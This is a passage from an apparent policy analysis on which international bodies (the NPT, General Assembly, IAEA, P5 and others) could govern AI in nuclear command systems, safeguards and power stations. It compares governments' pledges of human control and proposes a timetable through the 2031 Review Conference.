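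Some delegations complained in 2026 that Revision 1 lacked the 2022 draft's language on cybersecurity, according to the Arms Control Association. That language bears on (d), AI in power stations, because an intruder could feed false readings to software that monitors a reactor. The 2026 negotiators therefore ended up with less on both command systems and plant security than the failed 2022 draft contained, even though the wording on AI had briefly been much stronger.

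### What parties can do without consensus

The most influential NPT text on AI, the American, British and French working paper of August 2022, did not need the other parties' approval, so it still stood after that year's conference failed. The Biden administration made a commitment very similar to the paper's that October in its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Governments at the REAIM summit in Seoul reused the paper's wording in 2024.

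The three governments might well have adopted the same policy without the NPT. The conference gave them a reason to publish it when they did, and an audience that could quote it back to them. Russia's 2026 assurance likewise appeared in a national report.

Joint statements work in a similar way. In 2026, 116 parties, about three-fifths of the membership, joined a statement on disarmament and non-proliferation education. Japan's delegate took it as proof that countries with diverse views can build common ground. But education is an easy subject, because a government can support it without changing its nuclear forces or alliances.

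The nuclear-weapon States use the same method. On 21 May, the day Viet circulated Revision 3, France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint statement encouraging all five to hold talks on strategic stability and adopt concrete measures to reduce risk. The three issued it even though China had already said that it had "no interest" in such talks.

Supporters of human control could issue their own statement at the next preparatory session. If only the countries that voted for resolution 80/23 signed it, it would repeat a position already on record. Signatures from South Korea, which endorsed the idea in 2026, and from other American allies that abstained on the resolution would add something new, as would a signature from one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

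Each government chooses its own words in these documents, so Russia can promise "decisive human involvement" and France can promise human control over actions that inform a decision, without either having to say whether they mean the same thing. In negotiations on a final document, either could ask the other what its words cover. A final document would also give every party a commitment to cite against all five nuclear-weapon states, although governments might dispute its legal force.

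### What the next cycle would have to show

The next preparatory session is in 2028, and the next Review Conference is in New York in 2031. Rauf reports that the parties rejected a Dutch-led proposal to cut the preparatory sessions from three to two, so supporters of AI language should have the usual three sessions in which to raise it. But the next chance for a final document is five years away, and AI is changing so quickly that wording drafted in 2028 could be out of date by the time the parties adopt it.

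The NPT's supporters will have been right about the consensus procedure if all five nuclear-weapon States accept human control in a 2031 final document, in words at least as strong as Revision 2's. A final document that left AI out would be strong evidence against them, because the parties would have agreed on other subjects but not on this one. Another collapse over Iran, Ukraine or the Middle East would confirm that the process is unreliable, but it would show little about AI unless the AI paragraph had survived to the last draft with no known objection.

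The nuclear-weapon States could provide evidence earlier by voluntarily taking questions on their reports, which does not require a conference decision. If one did so in 2028 and explained whether human control covers its warning systems, other parties would learn more than they would have from any of the 2026 drafts.

Supporters could also test Russia's objection. In 2028, Switzerland or Mexico could propose a short, separate draft recommendation that copies the phrase "decisive human involvement and judgment" from Russia's own report, and ask for comments in open session. If Russia refused to endorse its own words, it would evidently be objecting to discussing the subject in the NPT, and better drafting would not help. If Russia accepted them, the other four nuclear-weapon States would have to say publicly whether they agreed.

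## Do votes and outside pressure change what nuclear-armed states say or do?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have publicly endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. Supporters of the General Assembly and the NPT hope that pressure from other countries prompted these statements, but the governments that made them mostly present them as existing policy. Whether pressure works affects the choice of forum, because if a vote leads nuclear-armed states to promise something new, it is worth holding even when they oppose the text.

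### The statements

Most of the wordings below come from a list kept by the Arms Control Association. The earliest joint text is *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its heading shows that the three governments submitted it to the NPT Review Conference, although Kimball, in a note to his July 2026 speech, places it in the First Committee.

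| Date | Who | Forum or document | Wording | What people must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | The weapons |
| 29 July 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | NPT Review Conference | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Critical steps that inform the decision or carry it out |
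| October 2022 | United States | Nuclear Posture Review | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" | As in July 2022 |
| February 2023 | United States | Draft Political Declaration | The July 2022 wording, as something governments "should" do; later deleted | As in July 2022 |
| September 2024 | France, Pakistan, United Kingdom, United States and others | REAIM summit, Seoul | The July 2022 wording | As in July 2022 |
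| 16 November 2024 | China, United States | Meeting of the two presidents | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| December 2024 | US Congress | Defence authorisation act | "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |
| 2025 | Pakistan | Reply to a UN request for views | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
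| 31 October 2025 | France, United Kingdom, United States | First Committee | The July 2022 wording | As in July 2022 |
| November 2025 | China | Arms control white paper | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Weapons in general |
| 24 February 2026 | India | Conference on Disarmament | "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" | The decision |
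| March 2026 | Russia | National report to the NPT Review Conference | "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| May 2026 | United States | National report to the NPT Review Conference | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Informing the decision and carrying it out |
| 19 October 2026 | India | First Committee | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | The decision |

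The Russian wording follows the translation in Strategic Simplicity, in which the leadership exercises "strict control" of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association used a machine translation that has "strict oversight" instead, so it would be unwise to read much into any single word. Kimball dates the Russian report to May, but the European Leadership Network gives 2 March, and Strategic Simplicity discussed the report before the conference opened in April.

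The other difficulty is that accounts of India's February statement differ. The Arms Control Association quotes India's foreign secretary as saying that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control, a phrase that could include decisions to move the weapons or raise their alert level. The official text published by India (2026) does not contain that sentence and refers only to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

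### How much the wordings cover

Suppose one model filters satellite data for signs of a launch, a second combines the results with radar tracks, and a third drafts responses for a president. A president who chose among those responses would satisfy the Chinese–American statement, even if no person was involved in the earlier steps. Under the 2022 paper, people would have to be involved in all three steps if the government considered each one critical. The 2022 paper does not mention AI, so its promise also applies to older kinds of automation, such as an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold.

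The American wording of May 2026 is harder to interpret because it keeps "informing" but drops "all actions critical to". Under this wording, an officer who read the combined radar and satellite picture before passing it on could count as the human in the loop, even if nobody had checked what the first model filtered out. The Trump administration also added "in all cases", which seems to rule out emergency exceptions but does not settle how many steps need a person. The rewording may be only editorial.

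"In the loop" is an awkward phrase for missile warning. The Pentagon's 2012 definition concerns weapons that attack targets and requires a human operator to select the target and authorise the attack, but a warning model neither selects targets nor authorises attacks. An officer might have to approve each of the model's outputs, or might only watch a screen and step in when something looked wrong, which specialists call being "on the loop". SIPRI found little clarity about how governments understand any of these terms.

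Congress's wording would prevent a missile from being fired unless people acted on the president's order, but it does not cover the information on which the president bases that order. Russia's wording is the vaguest because "in the field of nuclear weapons" could include everything from early warning to maintenance, and "decisive" could mean only that a human has the last word.

India's wording changed slightly during 2026. In February its foreign secretary said that humans "would" take the decision to use nuclear weapons, which reads as a description of Indian policy. In October its delegate, Manish Tewari, said that humans "should" take it, and called this a principle that India espouses, according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*. The later wording applies to every government but is a slightly weaker commitment about India's own weapons.

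### Outside pressure

Resolution 80/23, which Klare reports was the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command, came after the statements made between 2022 and 2024, so it cannot have caused them.

Some of the early pressure was domestic. In early 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, recommended that leading powers affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use. It also wanted the United States to discuss with Russia and China how AI affects crises. The United States joined the 2022 paper about a year and a half later.

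The case that outside pressure had an effect is stronger for Pakistan, India and Russia. Pakistan made its statement in reply to a UN request and referred to commitments that "some states" had already made. India gave its assurance in November 2025 while explaining why it had abstained on resolution 80/23. Three months later, its foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament that "we have clarified" the point, probably referring to that explanation. Russia's report came out three months after the Assembly adopted the resolution, and Strategic Simplicity identified no earlier Russian statement like it. Brazil and the Non-Aligned Movement were also asking for such commitments in their papers for the NPT conference.

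But Russia had another reason to write a report in early 2026. In the final document of 2010, NPT parties called on the nuclear-weapon States to report on their disarmament efforts, and Russia's report responds to that call. So does the British report, which follows a format that the five States agreed in 2013, according to the UK government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference*. The 2010 document was the last final document the parties adopted, and it was still prompting statements 16 years later, which is a modest point in the NPT's favour.

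Nuclear-armed states may also respond to comparison with their rivals. Before the 2026 conference opened, Strategic Simplicity expected other parties to contrast Russia's report with the lack of an American one. The Trump administration then published a report, and the United States told the conference that it had held a voluntary side event to discuss it. The conference gave the United States an audience for the report, but it is not known whether the comparison with Russia prompted its publication.

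There is little sign that pressure has moved the wording of the promises towards the Assembly's demand for control and oversight of the command systems themselves. India still promises human control only of the decision, and the American wording of 2026 is, if anything, looser than that of 2022. France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed the new text and repeated their old promise in their explanation of vote. Russia's reference to strict control by its leadership is perhaps closest to the resolution, but it is too vague to show that the resolution influenced it.

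In one case, objections from states without nuclear weapons led the United States to drop the sentence promising human control from its Political Declaration. Other countries can therefore change what a nuclear-armed state publishes, at least when it wants their signatures. The United States needed endorsements for its declaration, but it could vote against resolution 80/23 without anyone's approval.

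More recently, Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the ban treaty's review conference had affected nuclear-armed states even though they boycotted it. Her evidence, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026), was that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and that France had expanded its compensation law for test victims that same week. The conference may have hurried both governments, but veterans and test victims had also campaigned at home for years. The timing fits either explanation, as it does for Russia's report.

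### Older policy and bilateral bargaining

The governments' documents give some support to their account. Russia's report cites its military doctrine, under which the president decides on nuclear use, and calls human involvement "an absolute constant". A Chinese policy text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) describes a highly centralised system in which units strictly follow the orders of the Central Military Commission, China's top military body. Ballawar likewise traces India's position to a doctrine that depends on deliberate decisions by political leaders.

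These rules mainly concern which people may give the order. They stop a general or a missile crew from firing without permission, but they do not regulate a model that filters what the president sees. Older policy can therefore explain the promises about the decision itself better than the promise about "informing" it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States called their whole 2022 commitment "consistent with long-standing policy", but they cited no earlier document on the information behind a decision.

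Bilateral bargaining is the most likely explanation for the Chinese–American statement. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French pledge, according to Madhyamam's *No AI but humans must control nuclear weapons*, which drew on a Reuters story. Six months later Xi agreed to a statement with Biden that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already promised more, so the narrower wording was probably as much as China would accept. It isn't clear what China received in return, if anything, because neither government has published a record of the negotiations.

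Bargaining explains few of the other statements. Russia and India each issued theirs alone, and no other state is known to have conceded anything in return. The record suggests that most of the content came from older policy, and that UN and NPT meetings influenced when and where governments stated it. Drafts or instructions to diplomats could change that conclusion. For example, a Russian memo recommending the new sentence as a response to Mexico's resolution would be much stronger evidence of outside pressure than the three-month gap.

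### Whether practice has changed

Nobody outside these governments has verified any of the statements. According to the Observer Research Foundation, states without nuclear weapons argue that the danger is worse because it is difficult to check how far others have adopted AI.

The armed forces have meanwhile continued to adopt the technology. Kimball quotes the commander of American nuclear forces telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, where they help analyse large streams of data. Two months later, the United States reaffirmed its human-in-the-loop policy. The two statements are compatible, since people can remain in charge while software does much more of the work that informs them. But because the policy allows such different levels of automation, it is not much of a guide to the risk of a false warning.

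A change in practice would have to be more specific than a statement of principle. Resolution 80/23 called for policies that put human control into practice, but the Arms Control Association's list, last reviewed in July 2026, contains only statements of principle. The association also knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply the principle of human control.

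RSIS sees the opposition to resolution 80/23 as a sign that even non-binding texts can create expectations, and that the nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent this. That may be partly true, but a government risks very little by voting against a resolution, so a no vote is weak evidence that it expects the text to affect its armed forces.

Legislatures may have more influence than the General Assembly over what nuclear-armed states do. Congress can write requirements into law, withhold money and question commanders in closed session, none of which the General Assembly can do. Kimball wants new national laws because governments can change their own policies. The American promise has, however, survived a change of president, though in shorter form.

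### Testing the "wrong forum" objection

Russia has raised the clearest objection to the choice of forum. In October 2025 it opposed resolution 80/23, arguing that it was premature and that the issue was mainly one for states with nuclear weapons. Yet five months later, Russia's own report affirmed human involvement. By late May 2026, Russia had reportedly called similar language in the NPT draft unnecessary.

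On a charitable reading, Russia accepts the principle of human control but does not want other governments to define it. In a comment to the UN on military AI, Russia called human control of weapons that use AI an important constraint and said that a human is responsible for the use of force. It also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. (The Arms Control Association dates this comment to December 2024, but Russia was responding to a resolution adopted on 24 December, so 2025 is more likely.) A government that thinks its doctrine already guarantees human control might sincerely see an NPT paragraph on it as unnecessary, especially if it expected years of argument over the wording.

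"Decisive human involvement" has no agreed definition either, which weakens this defence. Russia could have offered the phrase to the NPT conference and explained what it meant. There is no public record that it did, though it might have in the closed talks.

A sceptic might conclude that Russia rejects whichever forum is considering the subject. According to Strategic Simplicity, Russia made clear in its national report that it will not pursue measures to reduce nuclear risk through the group of five nuclear-weapon States. This position is in tension with Russia's argument in the First Committee but does not strictly contradict it, because other states also have nuclear weapons. The report also lists measures that Russia will continue, such as notifications and communication lines. But Russia ruled out the only regular meeting of the five and, as far as is publicly known, has not proposed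 another place to discuss AI in nuclear command.

Its record on autonomous weapons adds to the doubt. Russia defended the CCW talks against a rival process in the Assembly in 2024, but it has resisted rules on such weapons in the CCW. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that US and Russian representatives had removed provisions on ethics and oversight from a UN draft on AI weapons. After the CCW conference that November, advocacy groups complained of years of obstruction, largely by Russia, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Those groups are not neutral, since they want a ban or strict limits, and a state can have separate reasons for resisting rules on drones. Still, keeping the issue in a forum Russia had defended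 did not make Russia more willing to accept limits.

Sethi and Samudra suggest that human control is a bargaining chip. Their view would gain support if Russia offered to accept language on human control in exchange for something it wanted, such as limits on American missile defences. No such offer is publicly known.

India abstained on resolution 80/23, but it does not object to discussing nuclear danger in the General Assembly. Since 1998 it has introduced a yearly resolution there that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. Ballawar interprets the abstention as a demand for a more inclusive process that takes account of nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. India could show that this is its real concern by adding a sentence on human control to its own resolution. It could choose the wording and would not need a new forum. In October 2026 Tewari said that India was prepared to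 turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement, but press accounts mention no similar offer on human control.

The dialogue on nuclear risks that Russia promised with China and the United States in Shenzhen is an early test of the two readings of Russia's behaviour. The charitable reading would be much better supported if Russia put AI in missile warning on the agenda, or at least explained to the other two what "decisive" involvement requires of an officer who receives a warning. If Russia kept the subject out of that dialogue as well, without suggesting another place for it, the sceptics would have the better explanation. If the three governments said nothing about AI after the meetings, that would not support either reading, because they might have discussed it in secret.

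## How the questions could be divided

Negotiators can more easily find a forum for a specific act than for "AI in nuclear command", which is too broad to assign to any one body. For example, given a proposal that officers check every missile warning from a machine-learning model against data from a second sensor, a negotiator can work out who would do the checking, who might object and what kind of document would record the promise.

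### Six rules for choosing a body

No body passes the four tests for handling the whole subject, but several could share it. For each proposal, a negotiator can ask:

1. Who must be bound? The lead body should include the governments whose behaviour has to change.
2. Who holds the knowledge? If the experts work elsewhere, the lead body should ask them for a draft before it negotiates.
3. Who needs reassurance? Those governments should receive a report and be able to ask questions, even if they had no say in the text.
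4. Which legal text applies? If a treaty or statute already gives a body authority, work should start there, because a new mandate can take years.
5. How much secrecy is needed? The more secret the details, the smaller the meeting. Governments can often publish a rule and keep the details of how they follow it to themselves.
6. How soon is a result wanted? One government can issue a statement within days, several may need months for a joint text, and a treaty takes years.

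The answers will often conflict. For missile warning, secrecy favours a small meeting, but reassuring other countries requires a large one. The usual solution is for the small meeting to draft the text and the large one to question it. If that fails, the question of who must be bound should take priority, because a promise from governments that do not run warning systems will not reassure anyone for long. Urgency should affect the type of document more than the choice of body.

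### Who would lead on what

| Question | Lead body | Supporting bodies | Realistic product by 2031 | What the NPT hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Nuclear command and control | Talks among nuclear-armed states, starting with China, Russia and the United States | P5 process, General Assembly, UNIDIR | Shared wording on human control, plus a list from each state of the steps that people check | National reports from the five nuclear-weapon States |
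| (b) Conventional forces | No good candidate; talks between pairs of rivals for now | UN exchanges in Geneva, REAIM | Incident notices, exercises, pledges not to attack command systems | A paragraph on risk reduction in national reports |
| (c) Safeguards | IAEA | National laboratories, states that volunteer for trials | A standard for testing inspection software | The standard and trial results, for endorsement |
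| (c) Warhead verification | The General Assembly's expert group on verification | Nuclear-armed states, IAEA | Studies and trials on mock warheads | The group's findings |
| (d) Power stations | National regulators, through the IAEA | Operators, Convention on Nuclear Safety | Guidance on testing plant software | What training is available to developing countries |
| (e) Help for would-be proliferators | Governments that host major AI developers | Security Council committee on resolution 1540, Nuclear Suppliers Group, IAEA | Common tests for models before release | How each party stops its companies from giving such help |

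The United States, China and Russia could begin on (a) because their leaders have already promised to talk. The Shenzhen dialogue is to cover "reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), so it could include (a) and part of (e). If the dialogue does not start, France could put the subject on the P5's agenda while it holds the chair.

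Warhead verification has its own row because the IAEA's authority over civilian material does not extend to warheads. In the preamble to resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly gave the expert group some encouragement by writing that AI's potential to improve disarmament verification "should be fully explored". The group can study methods without Russia and the United States, but it would need their cooperation to test those methods on their warheads.

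For (d), countries can already question one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose parties report on the safety of their power stations and review one another's reports at meetings every three years. Poland, which plans to build its first reactors, could ask France how its regulator tests software that recommends shutting down a pump. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative urges all countries to join the convention. It also wants governments to address cyberattacks on nuclear facilities and points to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Training and Demonstration Centre, where operators could practise spotting false sensor readings.

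### Example one: human control over launch decisions

The task here is to get the nuclear-armed states to make the same statement about human control, with enough detail for other countries to compare them. The wording could have two parts. The first would say that people will take every decision to use nuclear weapons, which most of these states have already accepted in some form. France and the United Kingdom have promised more, so the text should add that it does not weaken any wider commitment.

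The second part would list five steps: detecting a launch, combining the data, drafting responses, passing on the order and carrying it out. For each step, a government would state whether a person approves every output, supervises and can intervene, or leaves the software to act alone. It would not have to say which models it uses or where. Lebanon24's *العالم أمام مفترق طرق.. الأمم المتحدة تحذر من خطر عسكري جديد* reports Robin Geiss of UNIDIR as saying that AI's spread into early warning, intelligence and reconnaissance makes it very hard to identify the moment when people lose control. This difficulty helps to explain why one sentence is not enough.

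Officials and outside experts would divide the drafting. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, recommends that official bilateral talks address the principle of human control while unofficial talks address practical ways to ensure it. The European Leadership Network project behind that paper brought together experts from all five nuclear-weapon States. In two table-top exercises, they explored how a crisis might develop if one side believed the other had built AI into its command systems. A similar group could draft the list of steps during 2027.

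China and the United States could then agree on the common sentence, building on their 2024 statement and perhaps on a newer agreement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and the account comes only from the US side.

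Russia could join through the three-way dialogue, and France and the United Kingdom through the P5. India and Pakistan could issue matching statements. Israel might accept a sentence about what any state with nuclear weapons should do, because it could endorse that without admitting it has any. North Korea would probably stay out, and the others should not wait for it.

The next forum would be the NPT, whose parties will hold their first preparatory session in Vienna from 10 to 21 July 2028. Under the timetable that the chair of the working group on the review process suggested in 2023, national reports would be due by 10 April and written questions by 10 June. Each of the five nuclear-weapon States would include the common sentence and its completed list in its report. If China wrote, for example, that a person supervises the software that combines satellite and radar data, Indonesia could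 ask whether that person can also see the original readings. If China declined to answer, Indonesia could put the question in a working paper.

The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative wanted parties to set aside time for such questions in at least one preparatory session of each cycle. The 2026 conference did not adopt this rule, so the session's chair would need the parties' agreement to set aside the time. Alternatively, the five nuclear-weapon states could answer at a side event.

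That October, Mexico could propose a new resolution in the First Committee. It would quote the common sentence, keep the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and invite every state with nuclear weapons to fill in the list. This would include India and Pakistan, which the NPT cannot do, and avoid the narrow term "nuclear-weapon States" that weakened paragraph 2 of resolution 80/23. The secretary-general could compile the replies. France, the United Kingdom and the United States might still object to other parts of the text, but opposing their own wording would be awkward.

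Governments would update their lists in 2029 and 2030, and the 2031 Review Conference could welcome the common sentence in a final document. If that conference failed too, the reports and the resolution would remain. If Russia refused to join at the start, the other four could still report, and Russia could explain its own phrase about "decisive human involvement" when it chose to.

None of this would prove that the lists were true. A government could claim that officers approve every output when in practice they click through hundreds an hour. But a specific claim is easier than a general promise of human control to compare with a commander's testimony or a defector's account.

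### Example two: AI in safeguards

Work on AI in safeguards should begin at the IAEA and be taken up under the NPT only at a late stage. The IAEA already uses AI to sort information, so the task is to set a standard for when a tool is good enough and what inspectors may conclude from its results.

The IAEA could test its software for the spent-fuel cameras in a disused storage hall where staff move dummy containers, which would avoid using any country's confidential footage. If the model detected 450 of 500 staged movements, its detection rate would be 90%, and with the usual margin of error the true rate would be between about 87% and 92%. If it detected 18 of 20, the rate would also be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. A standard should therefore set a minimum number of trials as well as a pass mark. It should also require tests in dim light, with dirty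 lenses, and with deliberate attempts to fool the model. The IAEA could publish the results but keep the successful methods of fooling the model secret.

A few countries would then volunteer their plants. For a year, inspectors would watch all the footage as before while the software also analyzed it, and the agency would compare what each had caught. The standard would also allow a flag from the software to prompt an inspector to look at something, but not to support a finding against a country by itself.

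The agency's director general could report the standard to the Board of Governors. The General Conference, which meets every September, could welcome it in a resolution. Neither step requires all members to agree. The first NPT preparatory session will be in Vienna, where the IAEA has its headquarters, so the agency's staff could show delegates the software and the test results in July 2028.

NPT parties would then need only one sentence supporting the IAEA's use of tested AI tools under human review. They should not negotiate the error rates. After the 2026 conference failed, its president, Do Hung Viet, said of the draft, "My goal was to make everyone equally unhappy," according to the United Nations. That kind of compromise may work for a political package, but it is a poor way to decide how many container movements a camera system may miss. Supporters could borrow the Non-Proliferation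 and Disarmament Initiative's wording on respecting the IAEA's "mandate, technical authority and independence".

Once a government had endorsed the standard, it would find it harder to reject a finding merely because software had helped inspectors notice the evidence, though it could still dispute the evidence itself. But if the parties took up the subject at the NPT first, a disagreement like the one over Iran in 2026 could stop the technical work before it produced anything.

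### Where the four camps would disagree

Most people in the debate could accept the IAEA leading on safeguards. They would disagree most sharply over nuclear command, because they rank the six rules differently.

Supporters of the NPT care most about reassurance and the treaty's legal bargain. They would want the other parties involved before the five nuclear-weapon States settled the list of steps, since those parties might otherwise be offered a finished text to take or leave. That concern is fair, and the five could address much of it by inviting written suggestions in 2027. Moving the drafting itself to the NPT would be riskier, because Russia has said it opposes taking up the subject there.

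Those who favour talks among nuclear-armed states put secrecy and knowledge first. They might drop the 2028 deadline, arguing that officials in a hurry will choose vague wording. Supporters of the General Assembly would reply that without a deadline the talks could go on indefinitely. They would give the lead to the standing expert group that Kimball proposed. Their argument would be stronger if the Shenzhen dialogue had not met by early 2028.

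Specialists would want evidence before diplomats settle the wording of a commitment. If tired officers approve almost every alert a model gives them, a promise that a person will approve each output offers little protection, and governments should know this before they make that promise. But researchers can gather evidence while diplomats talk, and governments can state in an early promise that they will revise it as the evidence improves.

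The camps would also divide over warheads and proliferation. Ban treaty supporters would want any authority that verifies disarmament to include countries without nuclear weapons, while Russia insists that states with nuclear weapons play the central role. On (e), some developing countries might suspect that limits on what a language model will explain could also restrict their access to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV. The governments that host AI developers would have to show these countries what the limits covered, but could not publish the test questions without helping a bomb-maker.

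### Questions without a good home

AI in conventional military systems that threatens nuclear forces remains the hardest subject to assign to a forum. Saltini warned in a 2025 brief that AI in intelligence platforms or conventional forces can affect nuclear decisions even if a country keeps it out of its nuclear command systems, because a malfunction or manipulated data could spread. Rules on nuclear command would not cover these uses of AI, and neither would most of them fall under rules on autonomous weapons.

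The UN exchanges in Geneva are open to all the relevant countries. Another option is the UN Disarmament Commission, which, according to GCSP, deals with two subjects over a three-year cycle but meets for only three weeks a year. A third is Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an informal US-led initiative. Saltini reports that one of its subgroups had begun discussing AI in nuclear decision-making, though it was unclear whether the talks would continue. Governments could use any of these forums to describe the problem, but none is likely to limit what a navy does.

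Agreements between rivals are more promising. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships, and their navies then met regularly to review incidents. The rules limited behaviour at sea without restricting the ships themselves. China and the United States could similarly agree to keep uncrewed submarine-hunting vessels out of certain waters, or to alert each other if one strayed into them. Each would have to weigh the loss of intelligence against the danger of frightening the other in a crisis. Japan and Australia, whose forces also hunt submarines, would need to make their own agreements or join the one between China and the United States.

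Private companies widen the gap. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that SpaceX had intermittently throttled its military-grade Starshield satellite system, and that disruptions in satellite support for Ukraine's drones had undermined Kyiv. If a similar network also carried warning data, a company's decision could affect a nuclear crisis, yet no company is a member of the bodies in the table. For now, only the government that licenses or hires the company can set conditions.

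Software that searches satellite images for both enrichment plants and missile launchers could fall under either of two forums, which can be as bad as falling under none. The IAEA could set rules for its own copy, but it has no authority over an air force that buys the same product. Countries that worry about their launchers being found may therefore resist a useful safeguards tool. The agency could offer to search only sites relevant to safeguards and to keep a log that its members could check.

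### Resolution 1540 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Two bodies outside the main debate could help with (e). Security Council resolution 1540, on keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists, legally binds all UN members, including those outside the NPT. It relies partly on national control lists to define the technology that governments must control, so a government could bring a particular AI tool under its controls without a new Council resolution.

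The resolution would do little about a government that used a chatbot in its own weapons programme. Its committee consists of the Council's 15 members and works by consensus, so Russia or the United States could stop it from issuing guidance on AI. But when countries report on their laws, the committee could at least ask them to describe how they deal with AI developers. It is due to review the resolution's implementation around the end of 2027, which would be a natural time to ask.

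The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their nuclear export controls. China, Russia and the United States belong, but India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan do not. The group's guidelines cover technical information needed to make or use listed equipment, such as centrifuges. A company that trained a model on controlled centrifuge designs and sold it abroad might therefore need an export licence, and the group could make this explicit.

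The group's rules fit ordinary language models less well, partly because its guidelines exempt information in the public domain, which could include a model that anyone can download. The group also decides by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding, though members carry them out through national law. It could deal with specialised nuclear software but should not lead on ordinary language models.

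That leaves the governments that host the developers, which could agree on what help a model must refuse, test models before release with people cleared to see weapons information, and share the testing method with one another in outline. The US government's work with Anthropic shows that a government and a company can do part of this. The 1540 committee could then pass the general lessons to other countries, while the IAEA continued to look for nuclear material, which a model cannot supply.

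### Links between the bodies

Dividing the work makes sense only if the results from each forum are compatible, and the easiest place to start is wording. The five nuclear-weapon States could add "human control", "warning" and "decision to use" to their joint glossary. Other bodies would not have to adopt the definitions, but they could say where they disagreed. The CCW may produce its own definition of human control for autonomous weapons by its 2028 deadline. If it does, nuclear negotiators should state whether they use the term in the same sense.

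Cross-references would also help, like those in resolution 80/23 to earlier pledges on human control. The 2026 NPT conference adopted no text on substance, but the parties agreed to issue all the documents submitted before it ended, so supporters can cite them in later papers. Negotiators should choose their references carefully, because mentioning the ban treaty may please its members but give France a reason to object to the whole paragraph.

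The same experts could also serve several bodies. If UNIDIR measured how often officers fail to recognise false warnings, it could present the results at a REAIM summit, to the P5 and at an NPT side event, and delegates would at least argue from the same data. All five nuclear-weapon States have funded UNIDIR's AI centre, so any of them would find it harder to dismiss its findings as a rival's work. The IAEA could lend specialists on testing, as long as nobody took this as a claim to authority over weapons.

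Parties set the NPT dates, including 2031 for the next Review Conference, on 22 May 2026, hours before that year's conference failed, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026). Some papers from before that day give 2030 for the next conference.

| Date | Meeting | What negotiators could bring |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | REAIM summit, Nairobi | A session on conventional AI and nuclear forces |
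| Around the end of 2027 | Review of resolution 1540, New York | National practice on testing language models |
| 10–21 July 2028 | First NPT preparatory session, Vienna | National reports and questions; an IAEA demonstration |
| October 2028 | First Committee, New York | A resolution quoting the agreed wording |
| Last week of November 2028 | TPNW meeting, New York | A comparison of the reports with the 2026 declaration |
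| 2029 | Second NPT preparatory session, Geneva | Updated lists of steps; results of safeguards trials |
| 2030 | Third NPT preparatory session, New York | Short draft recommendations |
| 2031 | NPT Review Conference, New York | Endorsement of the wording and the safeguards standard |

Indonesia will preside over the 2028 ban treaty meeting, according to Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*. Indonesia also supported human control at the 2026 NPT conference, so its diplomats could carry questions from one meeting to the other. The American presidential election in November 2028 is a complication, because a new administration will take office in January 2029, between the first and second preparatory sessions, and may want to reword what its predecessor reported. That is a good reason to publish the lists in 2028, while the officials who drafted them are still there to explain them.

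### How the division could fail

The most familiar danger is duplication. Reaching Critical Will describes the First Committee as a "resolution-generating machine" that votes on repetitive texts every year. If Mexico, India and the sponsors of the military AI resolution each added a paragraph on nuclear command, governments could vote for all three resolutions and do nothing new. The sponsors could discuss AI every year but introduce a new resolution only when there were new reports to respond to.

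Texts may also conflict, as India's wording on human control already does with the Assembly's. Some conflict of this kind is tolerable, because the Assembly can reasonably ask for more than nuclear-armed states will give. It becomes harmful if governments treat the narrower promise as a replacement for a wider one, so the common sentence needs its saving clause.

The schedule would be hard on small delegations. In 2028 alone, a diplomat would have to travel to Vienna in July, to New York in October and November, and to Geneva for talks on autonomous weapons. At the 2026 Review Conference, the Credentials Committee accepted the credentials of 131 states, according to the United Nations transcript, and a few more arrived late. Close to a third of the parties therefore seem to have missed the treaty's most important meeting, though probably not only because of cost.

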